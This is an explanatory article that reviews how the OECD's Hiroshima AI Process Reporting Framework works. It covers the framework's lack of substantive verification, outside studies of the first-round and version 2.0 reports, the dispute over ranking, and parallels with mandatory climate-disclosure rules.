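# Assessments and criticisms of the OECD Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework

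## What the framework asks and what the OECD checks

The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework is a voluntary questionnaire in which organisations that build or use artificial intelligence describe how they manage its risks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, runs it for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, and publishes each organisation's answers online. The questions follow a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023. Several groups of outside researchers have examined the framework since its launch in February 2025. Opinions differ over how much readers can learn from reports that organisations write about themselves, and over whether a voluntary scheme adds anything to binding law. The answers depend largely on the framework's rules, especially on how little of a report's content the OECD undertakes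 to check.

### From the Hiroshima summit to the launch

G7 leaders opened the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in May 2023, when generative AI, the kind that produces text and images on request, was spreading fast. As Bogen, Kerry and colleagues recount in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), the group's digital ministers adopted a package of documents that December. One sets out guiding principles for everyone who deals with AI. Another, the International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems (the Code of Conduct), is more detailed and lists 11 actions. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook*, a guide for organisations that want to report, reprint them all. In short, an organisation should:

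1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life;
2. find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
3. tell the public what its systems can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them;
4. share information and report incidents to others in the field;
5. write, apply and disclose policies for governance and risk management;
6. invest in security, including against threats from insiders;
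7. develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks, where the technology allows;
8. put research on reducing risks first;
9. put first those systems that address problems such as the climate crisis, health and education;
10. advance international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate;
11. control the data that goes into its systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

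The Code came without any means of finding out who followed it. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 committed to developing one, and its digital working group, under Italy's presidency, called on the OECD to do the work. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries tested a draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. They included global technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and firms that specialise in AI auditing and compliance. In *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the OECD names 17 organisations on the task force that informed the drafting, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several of the companies whose practices the G7 most wanted to see therefore helped shape the questions.

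The finished version opened on 7 February 2025. The OECD (2025) asked for first reports by 15 April and promised that companies would be able to give "comparable information" on matters such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The OECD (2024) had raised the same possibility when it announced the pilot. Comparability here means how well a reader can learn how two organisations' practices differ by comparing their answers. The first round brought 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

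### Thirty-nine questions under seven themes

The OECD's original questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, groups its 39 questions under seven themes and links each theme to actions in the Code.

| Theme | Number of questions | Actions in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
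| Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Content authentication and provenance mechanisms | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Research and investment to advance AI safety and mitigate societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

Most of the form covers risk and governance, but in the last theme the OECD asks about digital literacy programmes and projects that serve the UN Sustainable Development Goals. It asks twice as many questions about these topics as about marking AI-generated content.

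A typical question reads: "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" Respondents decide how long the answer should be and what evidence, if any, to offer. Other questions could be answered in one word, such as "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" Eighteen of the 39 questions begin with "does", "is" or "are", though in just over half of those the OECD also asks how, or asks for caveats or examples. Some questions have several parts. The one on information security has five, ranging from how often an organisation reviews its security measures to how it guards its unreleased model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which someone would need to steal to copy the model). The OECD asks whether an organisation uses risk metrics and with what caveats, but does not ask for the results.

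Reports have no page limit or fixed format, and each organisation chooses what its report is about. Ema and colleagues distinguish three levels in their handbook: a single AI model, a product or service, or the whole organisation and its policies. They advise organisations to name the level at the start of the report, but the OECD's submission rules do not require this.

The organisation's role matters as much as the level. A developer builds an AI model or application, and a deployer uses one in its own work or services. A telephone company that buys a language model to answer its customers is a deployer, and if it also trains its own models, it is both. The Code is addressed to developers, as its title shows, and many of the questions are written as if the respondent has trained a model. The OECD has nevertheless accepted reports from deployers since the first round. Excluding them would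 have been hard given how broadly it understands the term "advanced AI systems". Bogen and colleagues cite a definition that would include even a spam filter: any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

### From submission to publication

An organisation first needs the right address. In the OECD's rules for the first round, it had to be based in a member country of the OECD, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental forum), or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. These conditions are looser than G7 membership but tighter than the circle of HAIP's supporters. Fifty-seven countries belong to the HAIP Friends Group, whose governments endorse the aims of the process, and Bogen and colleagues count 13 of them whose organisations cannot report,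 among them Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. (For three of the 13, all members of the European Union, they consider the position unclear.)

The OECD estimates in its instructions that completing a report takes three to four hours, depending on how readily the information is available. It offers a Word version of the questionnaire that colleagues can circulate before someone enters the answers online. It tells organisations to leave out confidential and proprietary data, so a report contains only what the organisation was willing to make public.

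Before sending the form, the organisation ticks a box to attest that, to the best of its knowledge, its answers are accurate and truthful at the time of submission.

Next the OECD Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, looks at the submission. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, which repeats most of the first-round rules, lists three things that the Secretariat will confirm:

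- the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction;
- it has answered all the questions;
- its supporting materials, such as links, are accessible.

The rules also state that the Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". An answer can pass the second check, for completeness, without containing anything about the organisation's practice. Ema and colleagues advise reporting organisations not to leave a field blank, but to write that a measure is not yet in place or that the question does not apply to their system. This is sensible advice for a deployer facing a question about training data.

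Critics of the framework use "verification" differently, to mean a check by someone other than the reporting organisation that what a report says is true. The OECD provides no such check. A report that described an invented testing programme would pass as long as its links worked. The rules allow the OECD to request supporting information that it would not publish, and to ask for further submissions between reporting periods. Either power could be the start of such verification, but the purpose of requesting supporting information is unclear while the Secretariat declines to judge the substance of reports.

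The OECD then publishes the answers in full under the submitting organisation's name. On the page where readers now browse the reports, the OECD says it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before they appear. The submitting organisation alone is responsible for errors and for any confidential information it accidentally reveals. The OECD also says that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework, which matters for companies that are also subject to binding AI laws.

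### The HAIP Brand and how to lose it

The OECD lists organisations that commit to the Code of Conduct and complete the questionnaire under the "HAIP Brand", a display on its website of participants' names, logos and reports. A listing shows only that an organisation has taken these two steps. The OECD says that it does not endorse the organisation's practices or the AI systems the organisation develops or uses, and that it does not certify compliance with the Code.

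The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page on any of four grounds:

- the submission turns out to have come from outside the eligible jurisdictions;
- the organisation has not completed the questionnaire in over a year;
- it fails to respond in time to a request for a complementary submission;
- it has acted out of line with its report, or has given information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

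Only the last of these concerns whether a report is true. The Secretariat does not check substance, so a breach would presumably have to be exposed by someone else, such as a journalist, a regulator or an employee. The published rules name no channel for complaints and no body to decide them. An organisation that believed its false statement does not appear to have given grounds for removal, but a company that reports one practice and follows another could lose its listing even if the report was sincere when submitted.

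The second ground depends on how often an organisation has to report, and the OECD's own pages are inconsistent on this. Its FAQ requires organisations to complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months. The launch announcement of February 2025 described them only as "welcome" to update each year, while an OECD blog post on the launch, *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future*, referred to "annual reporting expectations".

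Version 2.0, which replaced the original questionnaire on 28 May 2026, did not clear this up. In its guide for newcomers, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explains that the new form keeps the seven themes but changes some questions and mixes multiple choice with free text. The ministry adds that the form now separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can concentrate on the questions that fit its role. The OECD again only invites organisations to update their reports annually, both on the launch page (OECD, 2026) and in the accompanying press release (OECD, 2026).

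In practice, updating a report seems closer to an invitation than a rule. According to the handbook by Ema and colleagues, the OECD notifies an organisation's contact person after a year without changes, and continued inaction "may result in removal from the site". Yet on 30 November 2026 the OECD's list still included reports from nine first-round participants, including Amazon and SoftBank, that were more than 12 months old and had no newer version. The OECD may have sent notices, and it may apply a stricter practice to the brand display than to the list of reports. But a year's lapse does not by itself take a report off the website. An old report is still evidence of what an organisation once said about itself, though it is a poor guide to what the organisation does now.

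### Who has assessed the framework

The OECD's analysis *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) describes the practices that organisations reported in the first 20 submissions. Because the OECD runs the framework, this is not an outside assessment. Three other studies come closer to one, and each addresses a different question.

The earliest study is from Japan. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations in April and May 2025, for 30 to 45 minutes each. Seven of the organisations were Japanese companies and four were American. The interviewers asked what was useful about the framework, whom the reports were for, how far anyone could verify them and what would persuade organisations to keep reporting. In June they presented their early results at a meeting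 in Tokyo of interviewees, officials and academics. The other eight organisations, which included Anthropic and the smallest participants in the framework, were not interviewed.

In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues published a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two research and advocacy organisations in Washington. They asked how useful the framework was to people who had not written a report, and how the OECD should change it. They read the 24 reports then available, conducted interviews, and gathered 110 survey responses from researchers, public interest groups, companies and policymakers. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey records opinions but does not measure how common they are. The publication discloses that Brookings receives money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all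 submitted reports, and that one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it was published.

The most recent study, *Unmitigated?* (November 2026), examines how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks. The framework is only part of its subject, but it does cover version 2.0. It examines whether a report under the framework has to disclose which AI risks a company faces and which of its measures are meant to address each risk.

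## The case that voluntary reports build habits of openness

Supporters of the framework think that a report can be worth writing even if nobody checks it. To answer the 39 questions, a company has to find out what its own departments do about AI risk, and it may discover gaps. Once the report is public, other companies can borrow from it and customers can use it to question a supplier. If enough organisations report year after year, they may settle on common terms and a common format, which a legislature can later make compulsory. Participants, the OECD and academic researchers have each argued for parts of this case, though the evidence is better for some parts than for others.

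### What companies learn by writing

Most of the evidence that a report helps its own writers comes from the Tokyo interviews. Ema and colleagues found that companies wrote for five audiences:

- international bodies such as the OECD, to show that they follow emerging global norms;
- governments and regulators, whose rules they hoped to influence;
- business customers and technical partners, who need details for procurement and contracts;
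- the general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs;
- their own employees.

Only the last of these has much to do with a company's own governance, but many interviewees discussed it at length. Departments had to coordinate, agree on terms and clarify who was responsible for what. In a blog post about the study, Ema and colleagues write that many companies valued this work as much as the published report. Similarly, according to *G7 AI transparency reporting*, an OECD web post about its analysis of the first 20 reports, several participants found that the exercise clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. Eleven of those 20 organisations had also spoken to the Tokyo researchers, so the two findings are only partly independent.

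Staff from eight reporting companies gave more detail at an event in Tokyo in November 2025. Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026) recounts that Naohiro Furukawa, who had been solely responsible for AI governance at the technology company ABEJA since 2020, noticed things he had overlooked when he answered some of the harder questions. Akitsugu Ito of Rakuten, an internet company, realised that the company could extend many of its existing IT controls to AI. At Fujitsu, Momoko Hosono had to bring together research divisions, overseas offices and the departments for ethics, quality and security, which had different priorities.

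At KDDI, a telecommunications company, by contrast, Koichi Takagi replaced "your organization" in each question with the company's name and used ChatGPT to draft answers from information the company had already published. Colleagues then helped review and adjust the drafts. This is a sensible way to fill in a form that excludes confidential data, but a company that starts from its own publications is less likely to learn something new about itself. The companies interviewed varied in the same way, with some mostly rearranging public information and others having to collect new material internally. The OECD's estimate of three to four hours per report fits KDDI's method better than Fujitsu's.

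All of these accounts come from organisations that chose to report, and mostly from the people who wrote the reports. Ema and colleagues promised interviewees anonymity and asked them to speak for themselves rather than for their employers, which probably made criticism easier. Still, people who have spent weeks on a report have some reason to think it was worthwhile. The interviews were also short, and some ended before the researchers had asked all their questions. *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a set of slides for a meeting in Vancouver a week after the study's publication, also thanks Anthropic for its help with the interviews, so the sample may have grown slightly since. More importantly, the researchers did not measure practices before and after reporting, or compare the companies with similar ones that stayed out. Their study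 is good evidence that staff found the exercise useful, but it doesn't show whether any company then tested its systems more thoroughly.

The researchers also advocate for the framework. They propose an annual summit for participants in Hiroshima, and Furukawa said that an invitation from Ema was a key reason ABEJA decided to report. They also published complaints that the questionnaire was unclear, repetitive and too long, so their advocacy doesn't make their account of the interviews unreliable. It matters more for their recommendations, especially on whether anyone should rank the reports.

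### The dispute over ranking

Every first-round organisation answered the same questions, so readers may naturally ask whose answers were best. At their June meeting in Tokyo, Ema and colleagues presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly. According to Ema and colleagues' blog post, they worried that simple rankings would distort incentives, discourage organisations from taking part and lead them to compete over appearances instead of being open.

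The authors largely sided with the objectors. They think a report should count as "credit for transparency efforts", and that submitting one deserves encouragement in itself. In slides for an OECD workshop later that month, Ema and colleagues asked auditors, rating agencies, consultants and the media not to score or rank companies without considering how their business models differ. They also suggested leaving external audits to schemes separate from the framework.

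Part of their reasoning is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. Suppose a rating agency gave a point for every safeguard a company reports. A company that set up a programme against insider threats only on paper would then score higher than one that admitted to having none. In their handbook, Ema and colleagues tell companies that readers take an admission that something is "not yet implemented" as a sign of honesty, but a company that followed this advice would lose points under such a crude score.

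This is a good argument against crude scores but a weaker one against careful comparison. The authors list better comparability among their goals. If nobody says which reports are better, a company that explains its testing in detail gets the same credit as one that merely affirms its commitment to safety, and companies with strong practices have less reason to show them. Bogen and colleagues, who found the answers hard to compare, expect early reporters to gain more once readers can tell the strongest performers from those with a lot to improve. Many of those present also worked for companies that a ranking would have graded, so it would be surprising if they had welcomed one.

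In their Vancouver slides, Ema and colleagues want authorities and courts to act against deceptive practices, and civil society, the market, journalists and academics to detect and deter false claims. But that second group's job would be easier if they could compare companies' answers, so some of the comparison that participants disliked may be hard to avoid.

### What peers and customers learn by reading

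Readers can learn from reports without ranking them. *G7 AI transparency reporting* lists the main findings of the OECD's September 2025 analysis, by Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito. Organisations with highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add further safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and used more advanced evaluation methods. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but watermarks and similar technical marks were still rare, and mainly larger firms were trying them out. Companies that sell to consumers published documentation of their models or systems, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mostly through contracts.

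A small developer could use this to see which safeguards the makers of the most capable models consider normal. A policymaker could see that the whole field is behind on watermarking, which no single report would show. So publication produces some shared knowledge, at least once somebody has read all the reports together. But the OECD's findings do not include a case of one company adopting a practice because it had read about it in another's report. The post recommends regular workshops for participants to exchange good practices, which suggests that publication alone does not lead to much exchange.

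Evidence about customers comes mainly from companies seeking their business. At the November event, Muneki Nemoto of the telecommunications group NTT said that consultations from global companies and inquiries from institutional investors had increased. According to Tokyo College, he connected the increase with NTT's publicity for its work, such as talks at events, so it is unclear how much the report itself contributed. In their handbook, Ema and colleagues describe reports as initial material for clients vetting a supplier, with more detailed sharing to follow. Large clients can ask for those details privately, so a public report may be worth more to small customers and to outsiders who have no contract to negotiate.

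Salesforce, which sells software to businesses, has made the commercial case most openly. Paula Goldman, its chief ethical and humane use officer, argues in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026) that conflicting national rules are a primary obstacle to responsible use of AI, and that companies need a common framework and language now that AI agents plan and carry out tasks by themselves. Goldman writes as a participant, since Salesforce reported in the first round, contributed to version 2.0 and took part in the Tokyo interviews. Her colleague Aliki Foinikopoulou had earlier called the framework "an effective global benchmark" in *Building a responsible AI future*. Most of that post describes Salesforce's own reviews and safeguards, and Foinikopoulou mentions nothing the company learned from others' reports.

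Goldman's title is also hard to reconcile with the objections to ranking. Openness gives a company an advantage over its competitors only if customers can tell whose report is better. Nemoto, by contrast, described managing AI risk as an area for cooperation rather than competition. If he is right, companies can share what they know without being ranked, but then they need a reason other than winning customers to write careful reports.

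### From a common format to law

Companies that operate in many countries would like to avoid filling in a different form in each. Amanda Craig of Microsoft said in the OECD's (2025) press release on the analysis that the framework could help "align organisations on emerging reporting expectations". There are signs that the voluntary format will influence public rules in Japan. Ema and colleagues write in their handbook that the government plans to align its national guidelines with the framework. Miho Naganuma of the technology company NEC said at the November event that her company had joined partly because it thought the framework would probably match future Japanese policy, and it wanted industry's views to count from the design stage. This supports the idea that a voluntary format can help prepare for rules, though it also gives the companies that will have to follow those rules early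 influence over them.

A reporting format becomes settled only if organisations keep using it. Ema and colleagues noticed that words such as "safety", "quality" and "transparency" had slightly different meanings from one first-round report to the next. The habit of reporting is not secure either. Shinichi Kudo of SoftBank called the initiative indispensable for the healthy adoption of AI at the November 2025 event, yet SoftBank was one of the companies that had still not updated their reports a year later.

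The main precedent is climate reporting, whose history Alexander Saeri and colleagues describe in *Unmitigated?*. Companies first reported their emissions and climate risks in inconsistent formats, and researchers collected what they could. In 2017 an international task force recommended a common framework, which standard-setters later built into mandatory sustainability standards. Saeri and colleagues place AI at the start of this process, with the Hiroshima framework as an initial attempt at a standard. As evidence that disclosure can change behaviour, they cite the United Kingdom, where listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once reporting was compulsory.

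That figure comes from Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*. They traced emissions from power plants, steel mills and other sites to the companies that owned them, over ten years around the rule's introduction in 2013. They compared the change in emissions at sites owned by listed UK companies with the change at sites owned by companies listed elsewhere in Europe. The UK companies' gross margins did not change significantly, so the cuts do not seem to have hurt them financially.

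The UK result supports compulsory reporting, the last stage of the path, much more than the voluntary stage. More than two-thirds of the UK companies in the sample already took part in the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary scheme, and emissions still fell after the law changed. *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?* (Witney, 2026), a review of the UK evidence, describes an unpublished study by Jouvenot and Krueger that looked only at companies that had reported voluntarily before the rule. Those companies' emissions fell by 16% relative to peers after reporting became compulsory. Voluntary reporting may have led to some earlier cuts, which these comparisons were not designed to detect, but it evidently left room for considerable further cuts.

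The dates don't fit the path neatly either. The UK rule took effect four years before the task force published its recommendations, so that framework cannot explain the rule's success. UK companies did have an accepted way to measure emissions in 2013, and Downar and colleagues could also use figures that had been independently verified under Europe's emissions trading system. A tonne of carbon dioxide means the same thing in every company's report, but the Hiroshima questionnaire has no such common measure.

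Climate reporting also offers some evidence in the ranking dispute against the fear that scores would drive participants away. The Carbon Disclosure Project scores participants on how credible and comprehensive their disclosures are, and most of the UK companies in the sample still took part. However, investors and customers may have pressed them to do so in a way that nobody yet presses AI companies.

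It remains unclear why the UK companies cut their emissions. Witney thinks the evidence suggests but does not prove that reporting caused the cuts, and that the cuts were probably easy ones that companies could not repeat every year. Reporting may have drawn managers' attention to savings they had missed, and there is some evidence for this in energy-intensive industries. Companies may also have compared themselves with competitors, though Witney finds no causal evidence for this. Supporters of the Hiroshima framework rely on both mechanisms, but they have no measure comparable to emissions for checking whether either is working.

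## Criticism that the reports are vague and cannot be checked

Staff who wrote first-round reports mostly valued the exercise, but outsiders who tried to use the reports had more complaints. Bogen and colleagues give the fullest account of these difficulties in their January 2026 review of the first 24 reports. They concluded that most of the practices companies described remained "high-level and difficult to verify", even in the more detailed reports.

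The review's strongest claims are those about the reports, because anyone can check them against the reports themselves. The survey is weaker evidence because its 110 respondents were not a representative sample. Researchers were the largest group, and about half of the respondents knew of the framework but not its details. Reporting organisations were also asked whether completing the form had led them to change their internal policies, a question the Tokyo interviews had left open, but the review gives no count of their answers.

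Brookings receives funding from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one author moved to Amazon. These ties don't seem to have softened the review much, since some of its sharpest criticism is of large model developers.

### What the review found

Of the 24 organisations, nine were from Japan, seven from the United States and the rest from six other countries. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Their reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and half were 17 pages or shorter, based on the page counts in Bogen and colleagues' appendix. Length was a poor guide to content. For example, TELUS Digital of Canada submitted the second-longest report, at 43 pages, but marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

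Organisations also answered the same questions with different scopes and roles in mind. Thirteen reports covered practices across the whole company, ten combined company policy with documentation of specific models, and one was mainly about models. Eight organisations wrote primarily as developers and six as deployers, while the other ten mixed the two or took another approach. A company-wide account of testing may cover anything from a customer service chatbot to a highly capable model, so a reader who compares it with a report on a single model learns little about which company tests more.

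About a third of the reports linked heavily to outside pages, and about a third referred readers back to earlier answers in the same report. Some companies used links to add detail to their answers, while others gave links instead of answering. Larger companies, which already publish a lot elsewhere, tended to link more. Companies can rewrite the linked pages at any time, so even if the documentation is excellent, the report may not preserve what a company said when it submitted the report.

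Even companies that answered in full rarely gave numbers. They described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but seldom gave an error rate or benchmark score showing how well the system held up. They tended to confirm that they had policies on privacy without explaining, for example, how they obscure personal details in training data. Most also failed to separate what they were already doing from what they were planning or piloting, so even if everything in a report is true, a reader could mistake a pilot for standard practice and overrate the company.

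Bogen and colleagues found that some makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build on, gave less specific information and relied on documents they had published elsewhere. This is surprising because these companies face close public scrutiny and have the staff to answer in detail. Many smaller developers wrote in detail about risk assessment and testing but less about governance, and some treated the report partly as advertising. Page counts offer some support for the finding. MGOIT, a Romanian company with fewer than ten employees, submitted 22 pages, while Anthropic submitted ten. But Bogen and colleagues do not name the large developers or score individual reports, so readers have to check the claim against the reports themselves.

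### One question, two answers

The OECD began the original form by asking how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Anthropic and Microsoft published their answers on the same day in April 2025.

The answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a single sentence that directs readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. The sentence does not name any type of risk.

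The answer in Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is many times longer. It begins with general remarks about the company's commitment to transparency, the first of which appears twice. Microsoft then lists three capabilities that it tracks in its most capable models:

- giving significant help to someone who wants to develop and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
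- giving significant help to someone who wants to carry out highly disruptive cyberattacks;
- completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research.

If Microsoft rates a model as low or medium risk on these capabilities, it may deploy the model with appropriate safeguards. A model rated high or critical needs further review and mitigation before deployment, and the company says it will pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough. Microsoft has separate rules for how people use AI systems. For example, product teams must notify its Office of Responsible AI of uses that could significantly affect people's physical safety or human rights.

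Microsoft's answer is far more informative, since it explains which dangers the company looks for and what follows from each rating. But it doesn't explain how Microsoft decides that help with a weapon is "significant", or give the rating any of its models received. In its next two answers, on identifying risks and testing, Microsoft describes a procedure in which one AI model plays a hostile user and another judges how the system under test responds. The company compares the judge's labels with human ones but does not report how often they agree. Apart from dates, the main figures in these answers are about the popularity of PyRIT, Microsoft's free testing tool, which had more than 2,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

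For more than 30 of the 39 questions, Anthropic only referred readers elsewhere. But it said that its public documentation includes the results of its risk evaluations and red teaming, and it linked to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a document about that model and its tests. Readers who followed the links might find more test results there than in Microsoft's long answers on testing, so it would be too simple to call Microsoft open and Anthropic evasive.

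Both companies submitted new reports in 2026, according to the OECD's list, so this comparison may not reflect what they disclose now.

### Three faults and their remedies

Critics tend to run together three problems: vague questions, evasive answers and the absence of verification. They need different remedies.

The OECD asked whether organisations use incident reports, including those from others, to help identify risks, and allowed only yes or no answers. Anthropic and Microsoft both answered yes. Their answers are easy to compare but almost useless, because the question asked for too little, not because either company was evasive. Bogen and colleagues suggest follow-up questions on risk identification, such as how an organisation prioritises risks, who has authority over high-risk decisions and whether its safety teams are independent of commercial pressure. They also want some quantitative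 measures and a minimum standard for what a report should cover.

Microsoft answered the question about classifying risks at length, so the question's wording does not explain why Anthropic wrote only one sentence. Better instructions would help more than rewording the question. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the form, even if they have to copy and paste from existing documents, and briefly explain any link. They also want the OECD to publish short examples of good answers, and companies to distinguish measures already in place from planned ones. The OECD could enforce such instructions with little extra work, since its Secretariat already confirms that every question has an answer and could also return reports in which most answers are only links.

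Even with these remedies, outsiders could not tell whether Microsoft applies its ratings as described unless someone checked. Bogen and colleagues propose that companies disclose in their reports whether any parts have been independently audited, by whom, when and with what findings. The proposal is modest because it would not oblige anyone to commission an audit, and the company itself would make the disclosure. But a named auditor could contradict a false statement, and readers would know which parts of a report had not been independently audited.

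It makes sense to improve the questions and answers before auditing them, because an auditor can hardly check an assurance that a company takes safety seriously. An auditor could check a more specific statement, such as Microsoft's that a team independent of its product groups tests its highest-risk models before release.

### Why companies may resist comparison

Better questions would make reports easier to compare, so good practice would be more visible and better rewarded. But as Bogen and colleagues point out, clearer comparison would also expose the companies that lag behind, which gives them a reason to oppose it. Because the scheme is voluntary, they can also stay out.

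This argument is based on reasoning about incentives and does not include a count of how many companies hold either view. The objections to ranking at the Tokyo meeting are consistent with it, but Microsoft's public position is not. According to IT Brief Australia, the company regards the lack of consistent measurement as a major gap in the industry, and it took part in an informal OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0. But Microsoft wrote the longest first-round report and may expect to do well in a comparison. Supporting consistent measurement in principle is also easier than publishing one's own results.

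Making reports easier to compare can discourage companies from taking part, but it doesn't always. Some of the people Bogen and colleagues consulted said the freedom of the original form could put companies off, because deciding what to include and how to present it took time. More structure could therefore make reporting easier, especially for small companies, as long as the OECD does not ask for too much detail. Bogen and colleagues also suggest that governments and large deployers could take good reports into account when they choose suppliers, partners or projects to fund. That would reward careful reporting, but someone would have to judge which reports were good.

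### How far version 2.0 fixes these problems

The new questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups. Most questions combine checkboxes with space for a description. The OECD (2026) refined the questionnaire in a pilot with organisations from seven countries. One aim was to make reporting simpler for small and medium-sized companies.

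The questions have improved. Organisations now have to explain how they use incident reports after deployment, so they can no longer just answer yes. The OECD has also split up a first-round question that covered risk metrics, channels for reporting problems and rewards for disclosing them. The question on insider threats used to ask only whether a company had a programme to detect them, but now lists measures such as staff vetting, monitoring for unauthorised access and procedures for escalating concerns. The OECD also asks who decides whether to deploy a model or system and on what evidence, which is close to a follow-up question that Bogen and colleagues had suggested.

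In the question about classifying risks, an organisation can now tick that it has an internal classification of risks, or that it has set capability thresholds. A separate question covers how it decides that a severe risk is unreasonable. Readers will be able to count how many organisations have thresholds, but a company with three carefully defined thresholds ticks the same box as a company with one loose threshold. Readers can see the difference only in the free-text answers, and the questionnaire doesn't tell organisations not to answer with only a link.

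Each question now carries a recommendation for model developers, application developers, deployers or a combination of them. This is of limited help because the OECD recommends 21 of the 31 questions to all three groups and only one, on the sources of training data, to model developers alone. Deployers can skip nine questions. Organisations must state their role and can state their size, but readers can browse the public list of reports only by keyword, country or reporting period. Bogen and colleagues had recommended filters for type and size of organisation, and the OECD now collects most of the information it would need to add them.

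The form still has no clear place for test results. After most questions, organisations can name the tools or metrics they use, but the OECD does not ask what the metrics showed. It asks whether summaries of test results are public and where to find them, so a report need not include the results.

The distinction between plans and current practice is somewhat clearer. Most tick-boxes describe what an organisation does now, so ticking one for a future plan would be inaccurate. The OECD explicitly invites organisations to mention measures planned or in testing in only one place, a follow-up question about telling users that they are dealing with AI. In a question about controls on AI agents, organisations can tick "Not currently implemented".

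The OECD has done least about verification. Organisations can report that outsiders have red-teamed their systems and whether national AI safety institutes took part. This is useful, but red-teaming does not check the report itself, and organisations have no field for marking independently audited answers.

### What the first 31 new reports show

In the OECD blog post *Inside AI risk management* (23 November 2026), Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo draw on 31 reports submitted under version 2.0 between June and September. They argue that the new format makes practices easier to compare because readers can see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. A fuller OECD analysis will include reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

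The questions on AI agents are a good test of this claim, because the original questionnaire had no questions specifically about agents. In OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, Russo and Choi find that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Of those 26:

- 20 report specific practices for identifying risks from agents' capabilities;
- 16 describe how they deal with agents in managing risks throughout a system's life;
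- 8 describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach, instead of the model alone.

Nobody could have produced these figures from first-round reports. They are useful because an agent built on a well-tested model can still do damage if its owner connects it to the wrong tools. One of the 31 organisations, a business with fewer than ten employees, assesses each AI tool partly by "what it could do without human action", which suggests that small companies can also take the more thorough approach.

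The counts are a good guide to which topics organisations address in their reports, but not to how well they control their agents. Eight organisations described an assessment of the whole system, but others may carry one out without describing it. The practices of all 20 organisations are also only self-reported. Each organisation counts once, whether it runs a handful of internal research agents or includes agents in thousands of product releases.

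### Safeguards without named risks

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues accept that version 2.0 is an improvement, but they object that the OECD still does not ask organisations which AI risks they face or which measures address each risk. An organisation could therefore describe its whole risk management process without naming any risk. For example, a company could say that employees review its AI system's decisions without saying whether those employees check for discrimination, fraud or something else.

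These criticisms mostly hold for the new form. In the question about unreasonable risks, organisations may give examples of situations in which their systems could be dangerous, but they don't have to. In another question, they list their practices by stage of a system's life, from planning to operation, rather than by risk. The objection is weaker for privacy, cybersecurity and copyright, because the OECD asks about measures for each separately. It also asks about measures to ensure fairness, which is relevant to discrimination, but only at the stage of collecting and preparing data. It has no similar question about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend.

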